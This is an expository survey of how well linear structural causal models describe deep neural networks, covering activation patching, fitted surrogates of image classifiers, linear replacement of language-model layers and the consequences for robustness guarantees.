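# Limits of linear structural causal models of deep neural networks, and the consequences for causal approaches to robustness

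## Structural causal models, neural networks and robustness

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically, using an equation for each variable that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists use SCMs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system, which they cannot in general do from correlations alone. In a linear SCM, the simplest kind, every equation is a weighted sum. In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for working out correlations from the diagrams of linear SCMs.

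Researchers now apply structural causal models to deep neural networks, the layered programs behind image classifiers and language models. Some want to explain what happens inside a trained network, while others want predictors that keep working when the data change. Linear models appeal to both groups because their effects are easy to estimate, add up and bound. But neural networks are nonlinear, and the processes that produce their data often are too, so both uses rely on an approximation that may fail.

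### Equations, graphs and interventions

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, give the standard definition. An SCM consists of a set of variables that the model explains, a set of outside variables that it does not explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the outside variables. In symbols, each explained variable follows an assignment

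Vᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the outside, or noise, variable. Noise here means everything that affects Vᵢ and that the modeller left out. Once the noise variables have values, the functions fix all the others.

The causal graph of an SCM has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Most work assumes that the arrows never form a loop. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) stress in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* that the arrows run only one way, because the equations are assignments and cannot be reversed. For example, a change in air pressure moves the needle of a barometer, but moving the needle by hand does not change the air pressure.

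An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x and leaves all other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow that points into X, because X no longer depends on its former causes. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) gives the example of Joe, whose salary we know, and asks what it would have been with a different number of years of education. To answer, we use the known facts to infer Joe's noise values, replace the equation for education with the new value, and solve the model again with the same noise.

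Questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals differ in kind, and data of one kind are rarely enough to answer questions of the next. Xia and colleagues prove that this also holds for neural models. Without further assumptions about the causal structure, a network can match the observed data perfectly and still mispredict the effect of an intervention.

### Linear models and the path rule

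Take three variables, X, Z and Y, with the equations

Z = 2X + U₁
Y = 3Z + U₂.

The graph is a chain, X → Z → Y. Raising X by 1 raises Z by 2, and each unit of Z adds 3 to Y, so the effect of X on Y is 2 × 3 = 6. If we add a direct arrow from X to Y with weight −1, then Y = 3Z − X + U₂. The path through Z contributes 6 and the direct path contributes −1, so the total effect is 5.

In the general case, we likewise multiply the weights along each directed path from cause to effect and add the products to get the total effect. *Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment* (2019) states this rule in full generality. The weight on the direct arrow is the direct effect, and the sum over the remaining paths is the indirect effect.

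Let U₁ = 1, U₂ = 4 and X = 1. Then Z = 3 and Y = 9 − 1 + 4 = 12. Under do(X = 2), Z becomes 5 and Y becomes 15 − 2 + 4 = 17, which is 5 more. Someone who saw only X = 1, Z = 3 and Y = 12 could solve for the two noise values and use them to compute a counterfactual, namely that Y would have been 17 had X been 2.

Effects in a linear model have three properties. First, they are proportional to the size of the change. Raising X by one raises Y by 5, so raising X by ten raises Y by 50. Second, they do not depend on context. The 5 stays the same for all noise values and all starting values of X. Third, they add up. If an experimenter controls both X and Z, raising X alone by one changes Y by −1, raising Z alone by one changes Y by 3, and raising both by one changes Y by 2.

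The middle property, independence of context, is the most important and the most demanding. Pearl calls it effect homogeneity and notes that it assumes all units react equally to a treatment, which may rule out populations with very different subgroups. According to *Linear Models* (Pearl, 2013), this property makes linear analysis easy to manage but also limits the relationships it can capture.

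A linear structural causal model cannot represent even a product of two variables. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, consider y = ab and apply integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in output among the inputs by averaging slopes along a straight line from a baseline. From the baseline (2, 2), the method assigns a about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at the input (3, 100), although a equals 3 in both. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading, because only b differs between the two inputs. That criticism seems too harsh, because raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to y when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100, so no single number describes the effect of a.

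### A neural network is already a causal model

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. The resulting values are the network's activations. Without the nonlinear functions, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, however many layers the network had.

Three nonlinear operations matter most here. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's weighted sum rises from −5 to −1, its output stays at zero, but if the sum rises from 1 to 5, the output rises by the same amount. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use softmax attention to move information between words. For each position in the text, softmax attention computes a score for every position it may draw on, turns the scores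 into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of what those positions hold. This resembles a linear SCM, except that the weights depend on the input. Normalisation rescales a whole vector of activations by a measure of its size or spread, so changing one entry alters all the others.

None of this stops a network from being an SCM. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the translation trivial: the neurons are the variables, the layers' computations are the functions, and noise enters only through whatever produced the input. (A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, contains loops, but writing out its time steps one after another removes them.) Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small example as

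H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

with X the input, H₁ and H₂ two layers of hidden activations and Y the output. For a given input and a given intervention, everything inside is deterministic. When a language model samples its next word at random, the sampling comes after this computation and works on the scores in Y.

The exact causal model of a network, with its graph and all its equations, is available from the start, which is rare. Nobody can set the variables of an economy or a brain at will, but researchers can measure and manipulate those of a network with perfect precision, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out. Anyone who holds the weights can run an intervention directly, and so does not face the barrier that Xia and colleagues describe between observed data and the effects of interventions.

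The exact causal model of a neural network may have billions of weights, too many for people to read. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any black box is also a causal model with a single hidden variable that computes the whole output from the input. That model is correct but explains nothing. Useful explanations lie between these two extremes. One common form is a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as a subgraph of the network's computational graph whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. Another is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to stand in for the network on a chosen set of causal questions. The theory of causal abstraction defines when interventions on the simplified model count as matching interventions on the network.

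Narendra and colleagues made an early attempt to build structural causal models of image classifiers. Their variables were filters, each of which responds to a pattern anywhere in an image. In one layer of the classifier VGG-19, each filter takes input from 256 filters in the layer before. A full table of probabilities for one such filter would need 2²⁵⁶ rows, about 10⁷⁷, even if every filter could only be on or off. They therefore reduced each filter's response to one number and fitted a regression to predict it from the numbers for the previous layer, using linear equations in one version.

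A sanity check compared the causal model's accuracy with each network's on a standard set of small photographs. The causal model scored 0.902 to VGG-19's 0.91, but only 0.727 to ResNet-32's 0.924. It scored 0.830 to LeNet-5's 0.706, and a gap of twelve points means it does not describe that network very closely, even though it is more accurate. Similar accuracy is also weak evidence that a small model has the right causal structure. A better test is to change something inside the network and see whether the small model predicts the result.

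### Activation patching

The standard way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, reruns the network, and measures the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, researchers run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one layer at one word, with the saved value. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer gives a map of where the model handles the landmark. The reruns take a lot of compute in large models, so researchers often use attribution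 patching, a faster estimate based on gradients.

In an SCM, a patch is an intervention, do(H = h′), where h′ is the value that H takes on the other input. The choice of that input determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt had been the Italian translation of "The Colosseum is in", the same procedure would have located where the network represents the language of the text, since both prompts would have used the same mechanism for recalling facts.

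Researchers often express the result as a recovery score. Call the run that shows the behaviour clean and the one that lacks it corrupted, and let g be some measure of the behaviour. The score for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run is

(g patched − g corrupted) / (g clean − g corrupted).

With values of 4 for the clean run, −2 for the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

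Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions of patching as symmetric. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones. Suppose a component C is active if A or B is. Corrupting A alone then has no effect, because B still activates C, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that A doesn't affect C. If C requires both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect. Trained networks contain both arrangements. Some attention heads in language models take over when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

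Such redundancy also means that several small models may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where A and B both copy the input and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce every output. Only interventions on A and B one at a time identify the circuit with both.

Patching can show that a network does not follow a causal model even when the network gives the right output on every input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a very small network that computes "and". It has two inputs and two hidden units, and it outputs "true" when the hidden units sum to more than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. In an obvious causal model of the network, each hidden unit stands for one input. The first hidden unit's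 value is 0.45 on (true, false), and the second's is 0.5 on (false, true). If the first unit's value is patched into the run on (false, true), the causal model predicts "true", because both units now stand for true inputs. But the hidden units sum to 0.95, so the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way.

No input to this network produces 0.45 and 0.5 together, so the patch creates a state outside the network's normal operation. This is a problem for patching in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such states among the main risks of the method, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports evidence that corrupted runs can already push a language model's internals outside their usual range. A patching result is an exact fact about the network under that intervention, but it may not describe what the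 network does on ordinary inputs.

### The graph of the network and the graph of the data

The discussion of networks so far concerns the network's own causal graph, whose nodes are parts of the trained model and whose arrows are its computations. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up example in which a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the score of "Prize". The arrow from the head to the neuron belongs to the network's graph and does not represent a causal relation between things in the world, such as committees and prizes.

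The causal graph of the data describes the process in the world that produced the inputs and labels. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, discusses an example from a benchmark of restaurant reviews. The quality of the food, the service, the noise and the ambiance influence what the diner writes, and a classifier then predicts a star rating from the text. The arrow from food to review belongs to the graph of the data, so intervening on it would require serving a worse meal and waiting for a new review, whereas one can intervene on the classifier's graph by overwriting a number in memory.

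The two graphs share the network's input, so one can join them into a single model to ask how food quality affects the predicted rating. The network's graph is known exactly and has no internal noise, whereas researchers usually have to assume the data's graph or infer it from limited evidence, and much of what shapes a review never appears in any dataset. A linear model may also suit one graph and not the other, since a nonlinear network can learn from data that a linear process generated, and the reverse also happens.

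### Two kinds of robustness, and what counts as a guarantee

A model is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change. One such change is distribution shift, where the data distribution differs between training and use. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's X-rays may be used at another hospital with different machines and patients. Each setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one year, is called an environment. In causal terms, a shift is a change somewhere in the graph of the data, and causal methods rest on the hope that the unchanged equations can still support a prediction.

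An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Typically, a classifier assigns an image to the wrong class because of small changes to many pixels that a person cannot see. The attacker changes the input of the network's graph directly and does not need to alter anything the image depicts. The attacker also chooses the change for its effect on that particular network, whereas nobody chooses a shift between hospitals for such an effect.

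For either kind, testing measures how a model did on the cases that someone tried, while a guarantee is a proof that covers every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. A guarantee against adversarial examples is called a certificate, and it proves that the model's output cannot change for any input in the set. For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose the score is 2x₁ − x₂ plus a constant, the class depends on the sign of the score, and some input scores 0.5. If an attacker can move each of the two numbers by at most 0.1, the score can move by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it stays positive. This proves that the class stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs the attacker could produce, whereas testing a thousand of them would cover only those thousand.

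The statistical bound lies between the two. Asiaee observes that interpretability studies usually report a single average from a few thousand interventions, and supplies confidence intervals for it. Under the simplest formula, estimating an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 18,400 randomly drawn tests. Asiaee describes this as certifying such claims, but the proof covers only an average over a specified distribution of inputs and interventions. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1 results in a different, harder claim. An average also gives no protection against an attacker, who needs only one input on which the model fails.

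A guarantee against distribution shift bounds the error over every distribution in a stated family, for example all those produced by intervening on certain variables in the causal graph of the data. This guarantee depends more on its assumptions than the certificate above, for which the classifier's weights are known and anyone can check the calculation. If the assumed graph is wrong, the theorem is still true, but the data at the hospital where the model is used may fall outside the family it covers.

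## Why fixed linear equations fail to reproduce a network, and how large the error is

A linear SCM can have as many layers of variables as the network it describes, but a single linear equation can always compute the same output from the inputs. If a hidden layer follows h = Ax + a and the output follows y = Bh + b, where A and B are matrices of weights and a and b are constants, then substituting for h gives y = BAx + (Ba + b). This is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the same substitution works for any number of layers. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) shows this collapse for one component of language models, whose two layers would reduce to a single matrix without the nonlinear function between them. The layered SCM does still let an experimenter intervene on individual hidden variables.

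A weighted sum also cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For a function f of two inputs, we can measure the interaction by comparing the effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 1 with the same effect when x₂ = 0:

[f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)].

For a weighted sum, each bracket equals the weight on x₁, so the difference is always zero. A neural network with just two ReLUs can make it nonzero.

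### A network that computes exclusive-or

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂.

On inputs of 0 and 1, it computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping either input always flips y, and the interaction is −1 − 1 = −2. A least-squares fit of one linear equation to these four cases gives both inputs a weight of zero, because the average of y is 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same holds for x₂. The best linear fit is therefore the constant 0.5, and a causal graph drawn from it has no arrow from either input to the output. Zero is the correct average effect but is wrong for each of the four inputs, since raising x₁ adds 1 to y when x₂ = 0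 and subtracts 1 when x₂ = 1.

Keeping the hidden units in the model does not help. If we fit a separate linear equation to each unit, we get

h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ ≈ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25
y = h₁ − 2h₂.

The equations for h₁ and y are exact on these inputs, and the one for h₂ explains two thirds of its variance. By the path rule, x₁ affects y by 1 × 1 = 1 through h₁ and by 0.5 × (−2) = −1 through h₂, so the total effect is zero again. The combined model explains none of the variance of y, which shows that equations that fit well individually can still form a poor model of the whole network.

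### Slopes and activation regions

A linear equation that uses the network's slope at one input, instead of an average over many, can still get the direction of a change wrong. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, we have h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.8. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 there, so the linear equation predicts that raising x₁ to 1 increases y by 0.6. In fact, h₁ becomes 1.4 and h₂ becomes 0.4, so y = 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, which is a decrease of 0.2. The slope is 1 only until x₁ reaches 0.6. Beyond that, h₂ is positive and the slope is −1, so y rises by 0.2 and then falls by 0.4.

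Any ReLU network computes a fixed weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant as long as no ReLU switches on or off. An activation region is a set of inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. The exclusive-or network has three regions, with slopes of 0, 1 and −1, and the boundaries lie where x₁ + x₂ equals 0 and 1. A region's slope gives the exact effect of an intervention that stays inside the region, but it may give even the wrong sign for one that leaves it. The same is true of interventions on hidden activations, because the later layers have regions of their own.

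Depth can multiply the number of regions. In the example, y depends only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, and as s goes from 0 to 2, y rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If we double y and use it as s in a copy of the same two ReLUs, the new output rises and falls twice. Chaining ten copies uses 20 ReLUs and divides the range into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 ReLUs in a single layer can produce at most 21.

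Montúfar and colleagues proved a general version in 2014, restated in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025). For n₀ inputs and L layers of width n, some ReLU network has at least p^(n₀(L−1)) linear regions, where p is n/n₀ rounded down. With two inputs and a width of 8, each further layer multiplies this bound by 16. The bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) cites this as evidence that deep networks are far more expressive than shallow ones of the same size.

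These bounds describe networks built to have many regions, and other networks can have far fewer. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates the number of regions in small networks and compares it with a theoretical maximum. At a width of 128, the estimates are about 4,400 regions for two layers, 6,100 for three and 7,100 for four, while the maximum rises from 66 million to more than 4 × 10¹⁵. Going from two layers to four therefore raised the estimate by about 60 percent, far short of exponential growth. For a causal model, though, the number of regions matters less than whether the intervention crosses a boundary between them. A linear model fails to reproduce the exclusive-or network, which has only three regions.

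Most language models use smooth nonlinear functions, which have no regions with sharp boundaries, but the difficulty is similar. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) replaces the nonlinear parts of a transformer with linear maps computed at the current input, and notes that these maps hold only very close to that input.

Linear models can work very well inside such a neighbourhood. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) built one for each prompt. They held the activations at all earlier positions fixed, measured how small changes at the last position pass from layer to layer, and compressed the result to 32 dimensions. They then added a small vector for a concept such as toxicity at each layer in turn and compared the measured effect on the final layer with the prediction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects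 across layers averaged about 0.995 in GPT-2-large, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.77 in the smallest GPT-2, so the linear description improved with model size.

Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the linear model to plan how to spread an intervention over several layers, which generally required two to five times less total change than pushing equally on every layer. However, a correlation across layers tests the pattern of effects better than their size, because it would be just as high if every predicted effect were too large by the same factor. The predictions also concern small pushes, whereas activation patching replaces an activation outright.

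### Surrogates fitted to image networks

Narendra and colleagues fitted linear equations for their three image classifiers to many inputs, rather than taking slopes at one input. Their linear version represents each filter by the norm of its response, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. To include interventions in the data used for fitting, they also set a random 10 percent of the filters in a layer to zero and recorded how the later layers responded.

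| Network | Average squared error | Squared error of the worst equation |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.361 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-32 | 3.44 | 307.3 |
| LeNet-5 | 22.2 | 375.9 |

Some equations fit much worse than average, and the worst one in ResNet-32 has about 90 times the average error. The errors are hard to compare across the three networks because Narendra and colleagues do not give the variance of the norms, so an error of 3.44 may be large for one network and small for another. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave nearly the same errors as ordinary regression in all three, so overfitting is probably not the main problem. The errors reflect lost information as well as nonlinearity. The norm keeps the strength of a filter's response but discards where in the image it occurred, which even a perfect nonlinear equation could not recover.

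A faithful surrogate would also repeat the network's mistakes. The LeNet-5 surrogate cannot have repeated all of them, because its accuracy is 83.0 percent and the network's is 70.6 percent. Their predictions must differ on at least 12.4 percent of the images, and would differ on 46.4 percent if the two never misclassified the same image. Even the VGG-19 surrogate, whose accuracy is within one point of the network's, could disagree with it on up to 18.8 percent of the images. The rate of agreement between surrogate and network would have been a better test than accuracy, but Narendra and colleagues do not report it.

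They then used the surrogate to rank VGG-19's filters by importance, setting each filter's norm to zero in the equations and measuring how much the surrogate's accuracy fell. They did not check this ranking against the network, although zeroing a filter in the network and running it again would have tested the causal claim directly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes judging a surrogate by its expected error over a stated distribution of causal questions, and we do not know that error for these surrogates.

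Another version of the experiment gives cleaner evidence about linear equations. Narendra and colleagues reduced each filter of VGG-19 to a single bit recording whether its norm is below a threshold, then tried several methods of predicting that bit. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, was right 92.6 percent of the time on average and 52.6 percent for the worst filter. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can represent interactions, reached 98.7 and 72.2 percent. Both methods had the same inputs, so the difference comes from the form of the equations, and the nonlinear form removed more than four fifths of the average error. The percentages make both methods look better than they are, because always answering "below" is right about 84 percent of the time if the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean and the norms roughly follow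 a bell curve.

When Narendra and colleagues ran the binary equations one after another, from the image to the predicted class, accuracy was worse than random guessing. They suspect that one bit per filter loses too much information. Accumulating errors are another likely cause. In a layer of 512 filters, an error rate of 1.3 percent means about seven wrong bits per image, and the next layer's equations, which were fitted to correct bits, take these wrong bits as input. Narendra and colleagues suggest using equations more expressive than linear ones.

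In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) avoided linear equations. They objected that gradients indicate causation only in the limited range where a network is close to linear, and that single neurons mean little to people. They therefore trained autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, to turn the activations at several depths into a few "concept" images. The training rewarded reconstructions that left the classifier's output unchanged. They then set each concept image to zero with probability 0.1, recorded the downstream effects, and reduced each concept to two levels, high and low. From these data, they fitted the probability of each level given the concepts in the previous layer.

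Such a model can represent exclusive-or because it has a separate probability for every combination of causes. But the number of combinations doubles with each added cause, so Narendra and colleagues would have needed 2²⁵⁶ rows for one filter. Harradon and colleagues list 14 concepts for a pedestrian detector, with at most four at any depth, so 16 rows are enough for most of them. The most influential concept had an expected effect of 0.175 on the probability of the output, compared with 0.097 for one that resembled a person's outline and less than 0.001 for one for feet. These effects come from the fitted model, and Harradon and colleagues report no test of its predictions on interventions left out of the fitting. Averaging a whole concept image and rounding it to one of two levels also discards a lot of information. Both papers are early attempts from 2018, and neither measures how well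 its causal model predicts interventions on the network.

### Why a close fit can still mislead

A simple regression network can fit its data accurately even when a linear function approximates its output poorly. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a network's linearity score as the share of the variance in its output that the best linear function of its inputs explains. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on x·sin(x), which has the same value at x and −x. The network explained 98 percent of the variance in the data, but its linearity score was about zero. As with exclusive-or, the average slope was zero although the output depended strongly on the input.

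On medical insurance cost data, a linear surrogate explained 92 percent of the variance in the network's output (a linearity score of 0.92). But it explained only 67 percent of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87 percent for the network and 78 percent for a linear regression fitted directly to the costs. The 8 percent of the output variance that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what the network had learned.

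Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices on the middle 80 percent of the income range. The surrogate matched the network equally well in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, with a score of about 0.65. It predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range but better in the top tenth, because the network's errors had grown there. A surrogate can therefore predict better than its network without being more faithful to it, and accuracy on the labels cannot show which of the two has changed.

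All these figures concern inputs and outputs, and the error can be larger for interventions inside the network. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives an example with linear probes, which read a quantity from a network's activations. The probe with the lowest prediction error had almost no effect when the experimenters used it to change the network's output, while a less accurate probe worked fairly well.

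### Linear replacements in language models

The direct way to measure the error of a linear equation is to put it into the network in place of the part it describes. Balogh did this with the MLP layers of six small language models. An MLP layer processes the activations at each position in the text separately, using a nonlinear function between two weight matrices. Balogh recorded a layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), fitted the best linear map by regularised least squares, and replaced the layer with that map. The error is the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

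| Model | Parameters | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% | +513.2% |

For many layers, then, a fixed linear equation is a surprisingly good substitute. In GPT-2 Large, no single layer costs more than 4 percent. But in Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer ruins the model, while layers in the middle cost less than 4 percent each. Nobody could have guessed this from the architecture, since all these layers have the same form. (The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, which Balogh describes as another catastrophic case.)

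Perplexity is also an average, and the errors are very uneven. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the prediction loss by 0.003 on the median token but by 0.45 or more on the worst 5 percent. Balogh found that the difficult tokens were not particular words. A list of words that needed the nonlinear layer in one set of Wikipedia articles barely predicted which words needed it in other articles, with a correlation of 0.04. Whether a token needs the nonlinear layer depends on context, but a linear SCM gives each arrow the same weight in every context.

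The error grows quickly when several layers are made linear at once. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 (counting from 0) with a linear map raises perplexity by at most 2.5 percent. If these increases simply compounded, replacing all twelve would raise perplexity by about a third. When Balogh replaced them together, it rose by 246 percent.

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found the same for whole transformer blocks, which combine an attention layer and an MLP layer. A linear map explained about 95 percent of the variance in what each block of GPT-2 adds to the activations. In the larger Mistral 7B, it explained 17 percent in the first block, 58 percent in the middle and 93 percent in the last. Replacing only Mistral's last block with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, from a baseline of about 11. But when Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence, the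 fit fell from 94 to 60 percent and perplexity rose by 151.

Salfati gives two reasons. Each block adds its output to a running total, so the errors add up. Each replacement also changes the inputs to later blocks, whose linear maps then no longer fit. The second reason is more serious for causal models, because an equation in an SCM has to stay valid when an intervention changes its inputs. Salfati's maps are accurate for the intact network's activations but become less accurate when something upstream changes. Linear equations of this kind are therefore least reliable for predicting the effects of interventions, which is the purpose of a causal model.

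Even explaining 95 percent of the variance may not be enough to preserve a network's performance. When Salfati kept only the 64 of 768 directions that hold about 99 percent of the variance in the activations of GPT-2's middle blocks, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. The later layers evidently depend on small differences that contribute little to the variance.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) is the recent work closest to the 2018 surrogates, and it also tests its equations with interventions. It treats a trained network as an SCM without noise, keeps some of the units in a layer, and replaces each of the others with either a constant or a linear function of the kept units. The test replaces the values of randomly chosen kept units with their values on another image, in both the original and the reduced network. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions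 after which the two networks predict the same class.

For a small image classifier, Asiaee kept 75, 50 or 25 percent of the units in the layer before the output. The best method replaced the units that had the least effect on the class scores with constants, and had an IIA of 0.858, 0.675 and 0.483. Choosing units at random gave 0.723, 0.538 and 0.378. Replacing units with linear functions gave 0.388, 0.282 and 0.217, worse than random choice at every size, even though a linear function can represent any constant and so should fit at least as well.

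Asiaee suggests that the linear functions overfit the data used to estimate them, or optimise a measure that has little to do with behaviour under interventions. There is probably a causal reason too. Units in the same layer do not affect one another, so a linear function that predicts one from the others relies on correlation. When the test swaps the kept units, the replaced unit changes in the reduced network but not in the original, because the linear equation adds a causal arrow that the original does not contain. This error would occur even if the correlation were perfectly linear, so more flexible equations would not remove it.

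Retraining can hide such failures. In an image transformer, Asiaee's linear replacements reduced accuracy from about 85 percent to between 2.6 and 4.4 percent, and ten rounds of further training brought it back to about 85 percent. The same training also restored accuracy in a network whose units Asiaee had removed at random. Balogh found that GPT-2 Medium could do without the nonlinearity in five layers without performing worse, provided that the rest of the network received some training after each replacement. These results are useful for making networks smaller and cheaper to run, but they are weak evidence about the original network because retraining changed it.

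In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the best linear and quadratic approximations to an MLP whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. They applied the formulas to a network with one hidden layer as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The share of variance that the linear approximation missed began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about step 4,000. The accuracy of the quadratic approximation barely changed over this period, and it still explained more than 95 percent of the variance at the end of training.

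A quadratic function adds squares and products of pairs of inputs, so most of what the linear model missed was curvature and pairwise interaction. Exclusive-or is again the simplest case, because it equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ on inputs of 0 and 1. But the extra terms require much more computation. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and Belrose and Rigg consider anything beyond quadratics infeasible at the scale of modern networks.

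Belrose and Rigg also found strong evidence in favour of linear models. Their linear approximation uses only ten directions in the 784-pixel input space. When they removed the four most important directions from every image, the real network's accuracy fell below 50 percent. When they removed all ten, the network did no better than chance, although people could still read the digits. The network therefore causally depends on the directions the linear model uses, even though the linear model does not capture everything the network does with them.

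### When a small linear model is exact

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) works out when a small linear SCM describes a large linear SCM exactly rather than approximately. Each variable of the small model is a weighted sum of variables of the large one, and interventions on the two models must have matching effects for every variable and every value it could be set to.

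They prove that these demands restrict the models severely. Two variables of the small model can never draw on the same variable of the large one, so the large model's relevant variables fall into separate groups. An arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ requires that every variable in the first group affects some variable in the second without going through another relevant variable. The groups must also follow the causal order of the small model. Finally, the weights must satisfy

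Wᵢⱼ sⱼ = mᵢⱼ tᵢ.

Here tᵢ lists the weights of group i's variables in Yᵢ, Wᵢⱼ contains the weights of the arrows from group i to group j, and mᵢⱼ is the weight of the single arrow from Yᵢ to Yⱼ. The vector sⱼ gives the effect on Yⱼ of changing each variable in group j, including effects through other variables in the group. In words, each variable in group i must affect Yⱼ in proportion to its weight in Yᵢ.

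For example, let Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃, with X₃ = 3X₁ + 3X₂ + U. Then Y₂ = 3Y₁ + U is an exact summary, because X₁ and X₂ have the same weight as each other in both Y₁ and X₃. If instead X₃ = 3X₁ + 2X₂ + U, no single weight on Y₁ is right for all inputs. Y₁ = 2 can come from X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 0, which contributes 6 to X₃, or from X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2, which contributes 4. Defining Y₁ as 3X₁ + 2X₂ would make the summary exact again.

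Together, the conditions on the weights and on the order are necessary and sufficient for a summary of a linear system to be exact, so anyone can check a proposed summary from the weights. None of the fitted surrogates offers such a check. However, Massidda and colleagues assume that both models are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, and that effects along different paths never cancel. The layer-by-layer fit to the exclusive-or network violates the last assumption, since its two paths contribute 1 and −1.

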